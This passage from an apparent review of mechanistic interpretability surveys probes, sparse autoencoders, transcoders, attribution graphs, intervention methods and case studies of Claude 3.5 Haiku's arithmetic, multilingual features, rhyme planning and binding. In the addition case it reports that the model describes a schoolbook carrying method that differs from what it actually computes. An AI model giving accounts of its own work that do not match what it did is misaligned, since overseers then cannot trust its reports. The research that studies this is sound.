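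The design also made sharing easier. Exoo and colleagues had left out the first layer's MLP, which they found unnecessary, so the network had only one MLP to add with. It could still have used separate neurons for plain numbers and variables, but the vectors that reach the MLP match closely in the two cases, which is evidence that it did not.

### Applying a new function to new inputs

The addition circuit computes one fixed function, stored in its weights. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, examined a network that has to work out a function from its prompt. They used a task and a type of small transformer from Lake and Baroni, who had compared such a network with people. One prompt might contain these definitions:

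A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink

The question is then A S B. S is defined to output the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". Every test prompt combined colours and functions in a way that was absent from training, and the network answered 94% correctly.

Tang and colleagues divide the network's method into three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce. First, the network replaces the colours in the function's definition with positions. The word "pink" in the definition of S attends to both D and S, and from their locations the network works out that D is the third symbol. Next, the network attaches positions to the colours in the question. B is third in A S B, so "blue" receives the code for third place, and "red" receives the code for first place. Finally, the part of the network that writes the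 answer goes through the definition of S one item at a time. The first item has the code for third place, which matches "blue", so the network outputs "blue".

Positions and colours here act much like the roles and fillers in Smolensky's scheme. The network can apply S to any two symbols because the rule depends only on their positions. Tang and colleagues found no separate code for the function. Linear decoders trained to identify the function from the network's activity performed at chance.

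They tested the account by removing attention heads and editing activity. Removing the heads that carry positions, along with others that have a similar function, erased the position codes from later activity, as the account predicts. When they swapped the position codes of A and B, the main output head switched its attention from the correct colour to the other one, while randomly shuffled codes had no such systematic effect. But overall accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads also contribute to the output. Removing any single head made little difference. When a network has backups like these, removing one part at a time can miss components that contribute to the output.

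The same circuit appeared in a second network with more layers, fewer heads per layer and a task with longer outputs. The circuit's method is general within the training format but does not extend far beyond it. Writing S A B instead of A S B reduced accuracy to chance, because the function symbol had always come second during training.

### A less tidy circuit for grammar

A network can reach a right answer in more ways on language tasks, and its circuits can be harder to interpret. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained one version of a transformer from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese, and another to convert them into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the held-out sentences,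 such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

Both versions were almost perfect on familiar sentence types. On indirect objects, accuracy was 47% for translation and 55% for formulas, and on subjects it was about zero. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a better network inside the trained one by keeping the weights fixed and training a mask that switched some of them off. For indirect objects, they found subnetworks that scored about 91% on both tasks. The full network therefore contained a better method than its accuracy indicated, although the search had used examples of the held-out sentence type. For subjects, the best subnetworks scored 57% on translation and 12% on formulas.

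To find out whether the better subnetworks used grammar, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from their activity layer by layer. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, though it should have had the same effect if the subnetwork was following the rule the test required. Part of the subnetwork's success must therefore have come from another method, which Kumon and Yanaka did not identify. In the translation network, this method was in place by about 200 passes through the data, while the part that relied on grammar kept improving.

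When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which a relative clause described an indirect object, the full network's accuracy rose by about 40 points. Most of the gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammatical information, so the extra sentences had made the network rely more on the rule.

### From small networks to large ones

*Assign and Add* shows that one module can handle inputs in different forms, including combinations absent from training, and that ordinary gradient training can produce such a module without anyone programming it or telling the network when to use it. It does not show that such reuse is typical. Kumon and Yanaka's network was also small and trained on carefully controlled data, and its solution was mixed. These analyses take a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues point out that their own measurements apply to one task in small networks.

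In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for shared arithmetic modules in 13 open language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted the same additions and subtractions in digits, as in "44 + 22 =", and in words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% with English words, 18% with Spanish and 7% with Italian. For each format, the researchers estimated which MLP units contributed most to the answers and kept the top 1%. On average, only about a quarter of the top units for English were also top units for digits, and the shares for Spanish and Italian were smaller.

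Models whose units for digits and for English words overlapped more were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. A model usually made more use of its units for digits on the problems it got right. Its answer was almost always wrong when those units played little part, and could still be wrong when they played a large part. These results fit the idea that a model generalises to a new format by reusing the module it already has, and that large models often fail to do so. De Varda and colleagues identified which units were active in both formats, but not what those units compute, which Nanda, Exoo and their colleagues had worked out in small networks.

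## How features are read out of large models, and how far to trust the readings

De Varda and colleagues could tell which units a large model used for sums in digits and in words, but not what those units computed. To find that out, researchers need to pick features out of the activity of a model with billions of parameters, and then test whether the model uses them. A probe can only show that information is present in that activity. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce hypotheses about features and circuits, which researchers check by changing the model's activity.

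### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity. To look for information about tense, for example, the researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, records the activation vector h at one layer, and labels each sentence 1 if it is in the past tense and 0 if it is not. The probe learns a vector w and a number b that bring

p = σ(w · h + b)

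as close as possible to the labels, where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The model may still not use that information. For example, a layer might have two entries, the second of which is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for all others. If later layers read only the first entry, a probe can identify past-tense sentences with 100% accuracy by reading the second, but setting the second entry to zero would not change the model's output.

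*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In other experiments, how accurately a probe detected a property was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it. Neuroscientists can likewise use activity in much of the human visual system to decode the category of an object a person sees, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

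Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. A probe might predict from one layer's activity whether a model will refuse a request, even if that activity doesn't cause the refusal. An earlier layer might represent something, such as a dangerous topic, that affects both the probed layer's activity and the refusal. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the probed layer's activity and see whether the model refuses more or less often. Even a clear effect would hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, and the model might also produce refusals in other ways.

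### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and then turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

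x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Raising λ lowers that total but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The columns of W₂ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns to compensate.

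Anthropic applied this method to the middle of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Anthropic's researchers believed that a complete dictionary would be orders of magnitude larger.

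The sparsity penalty can favour features that the network does not have. In the earlier example, the vector for "dogs jump" was the sum of [2.0, −0.3] for "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] for "jump". A dictionary with a feature for each word reconstructs the sum perfectly, with activations of 2.02 and 1.90 and a penalty of 3.92λ. A dictionary with a single feature for "dogs jump" also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of only 3.00λ. No dictionary has room for every pair of words, but one might include the common pairs. Finding a feature for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the combination as a unit.

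There is also no single correct dictionary of features. Joshi and colleagues point out that training produces a set of sparse features that fits the data, but a different set might fit equally well. Hu and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained separately on the same model found different individual features, though together these covered similar parts of the activation space.

Labelling features adds another source of error. There are millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a description of each one from passages in which it is active. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. Joshi and colleagues note that even random structure can get high scores. The descriptions and scores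 are also based only on when a feature is active, not on how it affects the output.

Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims with publicly available autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but found features on similar themes hard to tell apart. The example in their title is a "coffee" feature that also activates on "coffins", a word with the same first four letters but an unrelated meaning.

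### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the network. It does not show how features in one layer give rise to features in the next, because the MLP in between mixes them nonlinearly. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic uses, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

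a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training objective again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Here y(ℓ) is the true MLP output, dᵢ contains everything that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly a count of the active features.

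Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with their largest transcoder for it. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

A stand-in that agrees half the time cannot explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt and draw an attribution graph of it:

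1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity, including its attention patterns.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back whatever it got wrong at each layer and position. Each correction becomes an error node in the graph. The other nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the likely output tokens.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors in the network's normalisation steps, at their recorded values. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear.
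4. They calculate the edges between nodes, and prune the ones that matter least to the output.

The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If three edges contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 4, and the feature is active if 4 is above its threshold. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so the explanation stops wherever a path leads back to one.

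With the usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then manually group features that have similar roles on that prompt, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that worked in every case. The simple diagrams researchers publish therefore depend partly on their judgement.

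In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path leads from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter. "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed. An attribution graph shows what information attention moves between positions, but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. For "Ada Lovelace", it could show "Lovelace" being copied forward, but not how the second "Ada" led the head to attend to it, which is the step that makes the circuit work for new names.

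The corrected copy always gives the same output as the original model, but this is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the corrections would make up for even a very bad transcoder. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Ablation, patching and steering

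The way to test a hypothesis from a probe, a dictionary or a graph is to intervene on the model's activity. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Patching replaces some of the activity on one prompt with activity recorded on another. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to a second. If copying one vector from the second run into the first changes "Paris" to "Rome", that vector carries information that the answer depends on. Steering strengthens or weakens a feature, or adds its direction to the residual stream.

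Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by reversing the sign of a group of features and measuring the effect on later features and on the output. In the acronym example, reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". Across prompts, the results mostly agreed with the graphs. The researchers keep attention frozen in these tests too, so the tests cannot detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

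Interventions can also distinguish features that otherwise look the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Reversing one changed the answer to "Red", while reversing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages. When the question was about the code for green, reversing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

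The same researchers tested how well descriptions predict such effects. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer. A score of 0 meant Claude always ranked that feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. When given the passages that most strongly activated each feature, the usual basis for labels, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355.

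A lack of effect is harder to interpret because, as Hu and colleagues point out, later parts of the network can partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by different amounts on different inputs. The backup heads in the small network that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri studied had a similar effect. Even a large effect shows only that a component matters, not what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately stops them from singing properly, but birds that permanently lose the region recover. Suddenly silencing the region disturbs other regions, which can support singing well enough once they have adjusted to its absence.

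How much an intervention reveals about a feature also depends on its strength. In a demonstration that Ronge and colleagues describe, Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest normal value. Claude had advised walking to the grocery store but now advised walking across the bridge. The feature can evidently affect what the model writes, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role because it pushed the feature far outside its normal range. In their own tests on Llama, Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context.

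### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed these methods because they had concluded that single neurons were too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped build the original case for superposition while at OpenAI. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis and starts by reconsidering that case.

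Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one of its circuits, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it in spare capacity. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. He also retrained the network with newer architectural components, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became less specific, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, rather than taking on unrelated concepts.

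For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In models of this type, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he calls the two signs its poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it studied a different model with cruder tools. He acknowledges that the new numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

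Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from one pattern to a neighbouring one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. If he is right, the patterns that share a neuron reflect similarities the network learned, and so show how it generalises. Under superposition, patterns could share a neuron merely because they rarely occur together.

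Several researchers were unconvinced, according to replies reported by *MIT Technology Review* and summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, which did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internal computation, and objected that the essay misled the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked out the modular addition circuit, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remained an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

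In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some had several. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate them. However, the comparison was with random text, which is an easier test than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

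*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This may be why Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are so far apart, since knowing the main function of every neuron would not explain how more than a quarter of a million of them produce one token together. The research group has not yet tested the 90% estimate directly.

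Part of the disagreement is about what makes a neuron readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which supports the view that single neurons are not enough to explain factual recall.

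Whether a model uses superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions, is a separate question from whether each neuron responds to a single feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents dogs as [1, 1] and cars as [1, −1]. The first neuron responds to both, but this is not superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, the residual stream could still hold more features than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this arrangement in well-trained models, arguing that compression is more necessary in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

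*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that the two approaches often find the same features. In 13 public transcoders, many features had input and output directions that closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" typically made up about half of all feature activity in late layers, but were much rarer in early layers. They were also more stable across training runs. Among transcoders with about 32,000 features trained from different random starting points, roughly 94% of the neuron features in one had a close match in another, compared with about 9% of the other features.

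Transcoder features can capture things that single neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the share for neurons was close to zero. Neurons can be too coarse for specific concepts, but they are more reproducible than a transcoder's finer features, which depend more on chance differences in training.

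## Case studies of reused features inside a large language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers short prompts. Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for the model.

The researchers published only the cases in which they could interpret the graph, and they call these existence proofs and a biased sample. A single case, when backed by a successful intervention, can establish that the model has a certain mechanism and uses it on that prompt, but not how often the model works that way, because the researchers could not interpret most of their graphs.

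### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or it might find the state first and then the state's capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features both activate features that promote "Austin".

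Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital. Some of the effects on intermediate features follow automatically from the method of intervention, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

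They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The step from state to capital therefore works on whichever state the features represent, even if the prompt points to a different one. For places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly.

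The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The case does not show whether the model would still get the answer if its training text had never mentioned the two cities together. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that researchers have found a similar-looking circuit in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google. Measuring how often models answer such two-hop questions correctly requires tests on many questions.

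### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also had Haiku complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for antonyms lead to features for largeness, and features that detect the language of the text help select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features that the researchers placed in multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning.

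The researchers could change each part of the computation separately:

- **The operation.** They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The operand.** At the word for "small", they replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
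- **The language.** They replaced the language-detecting features in the first few layers with those for another language, and the model answered in that language.

These results are good evidence that the three parts are separate, since features recorded in English worked on French and Chinese prompts. However, the synonym features needed six times their normal activation. The antonym features also seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, a step the graph leaves out.

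To find out how common shared features are, the researchers compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activated 60 features and they shared 20, the overlap would be 20 out of 100, or 0.2. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The increase over the smaller model was especially large for language pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

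Overlap also rises with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, for instance if long texts activate more features unrelated to their meaning. To check, Anthropic compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations in preliminary work from September 2025. The last sentences usually overlapped more, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results fit the idea that the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it reads.

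Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often promote the English word directly, whereas the French and Chinese words depend more on additional features for their own language.

A shared representation does not require English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training data. For each feature they calculated

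H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

where p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. After rescaling, a feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. Scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture of languages, and also in a model trained on the other four languages with no English. Models with only four layers did not have this pattern, so it may need a certain depth.

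Harrasse and colleagues also switched the output language by editing a small set of features in the last layers. Their models still did worse in some languages than others. They did worse in Arabic partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble before later layers could use the shared features.

### Adding 36 and 59

The small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers as waves. Haiku learned to add from ordinary text, and its graph for 36 + 59 shows two main parallel routes. One route approximates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, they give the model's answer of 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

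Ameisen and colleagues call features like "6 plus 9" lookup-table features and explain why the network needs them. A feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers and is active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The contributions in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total, so the feature would also be active for at least one of those sums, even though neither makes 5. The same arithmetic prevents kernel models from learning transitive equivalence. The network avoids this problem by first detecting particular combinations of numbers and then grouping those with the same result.

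When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. The approximate route was mostly unaffected, so the answer stayed in the nineties. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though adding 6 and 6 should have given 92. The intervention is therefore stronger evidence for two separate routes than for an exact account of how the model computes the digits. Overall, the results agree with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics".

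Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph does contain a 6 + 9 step, but no carried 1, since the tens digit comes from the approximate route. The researchers checked that the same features were active in the conversation as when the model was given only the sum. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. One sum cannot show how often the model's explanations differ from its calculations.

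### The same addition feature in other texts

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One started at minute 6, and the feature was active just before its end time, minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. If volume 1 came out in 1960, the year of each volume is its number plus 1959, so the last digits to add here are again 6 and 9.

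When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature in the journal example with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The graph for this reference shares five features with the graphs for simple sums and also includes features for when the journal began. The researchers do not know how the model recognises that a reference requires addition.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In its graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed into features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second use. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest a general strategy, in which the model has one set of features for basic computations and the context determines how it uses the result.

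These examples resemble the small transformer that used one addition module for both plain numbers and variables. They are more encouraging than the results of de Varda and colleagues, who found that open models often failed to use their units for digits on sums written in words. The difference may be due more to the methods than to the models. Lindsey and colleagues started from a feature and looked for texts in which it was active, so their search would find successful reuse but miss sums on which the model fails to use the feature.

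### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contains features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" features promote the last word and, through features for comparisons, the word "like". Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected Haiku to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

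When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed as well as the end. They also activated a feature for "green" at each position, but this changed the last word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

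Because the poems were a random sample, this result is stronger evidence than a single chosen couplet. It shows that Haiku can usually write towards a word someone else has chosen, but not how often it plans a word on its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

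Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, criticised the study for relying on a few examples from a closed model that outsiders cannot examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler intervention. To change a rhyme from "sing" to "light", they averaged the model's activity over lines with each ending, multiplied the difference between the averages by 1.5 and added the result at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in most models and often the words before it. Gemma2 9B's line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

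Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan. However, their intervention often worked best on the last word of the first line, where it would also affect a model that did not plan and only used that word when producing the rhyme. Better evidence comes from a test in which they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line did tend to lead towards it.

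Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it. They found both effects in open Qwen3 models on a simple task, choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose the right article, but did worse when the researchers removed its features for the coming noun.

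On couplets, the same models mostly lacked the second part. When the researchers injected a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models used it about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The graphs suggest that the models usually write most of the second line before attending back to the first to retrieve the sound they need to match.

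Models also differ in where they store the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's activity at one position with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, making this swap at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, and most of the rhyme information reached the line break through five attention heads. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion, the swap had almost no effect at the line break but worked well at the last word of the first line. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, so the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had the information there without using it.

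*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Because the public transcoders might have missed the relevant features, Jacopin also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with another rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks the result limits the Haiku finding but does not refute it, since the models were far smaller. But size cannot fully explain the difference, because the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used the line break and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not.

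### Keeping track of who loves what

The Haiku cases mostly concern facts and operations that the model learned in training. A model also has to combine information that first appears in the prompt. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it must match each name with the right food. Researchers call this binding, and Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem with their example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

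Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied binding in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models remember the position of each pair, such as "second in the list". To test this, the researchers designed prompts on which different mechanisms would lead to different answers. One prompt is:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

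A second prompt rearranges the pairs and asks about Ann:

Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers took the activity at the last token of the second prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the first. Each mechanism would then give a different answer:

| Mechanism | Information copied from the second prompt | Answer to the first prompt |
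|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

All three mechanisms occurred. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer almost entirely for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms help make up for this weakness.

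The model uses the reflexive mechanism because attention can only draw on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", it can store information about Tim at "tea", but it cannot store information about tea at "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore cannot search for a name that has "tea" stored with it and needs a pointer to the name itself. To check that this was a pointer rather than the answer, the researchers used a second prompt in which Ann loves cod, a word absent from the first. Copying activity from the second prompt into the first before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did.

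Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

Y(i) = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

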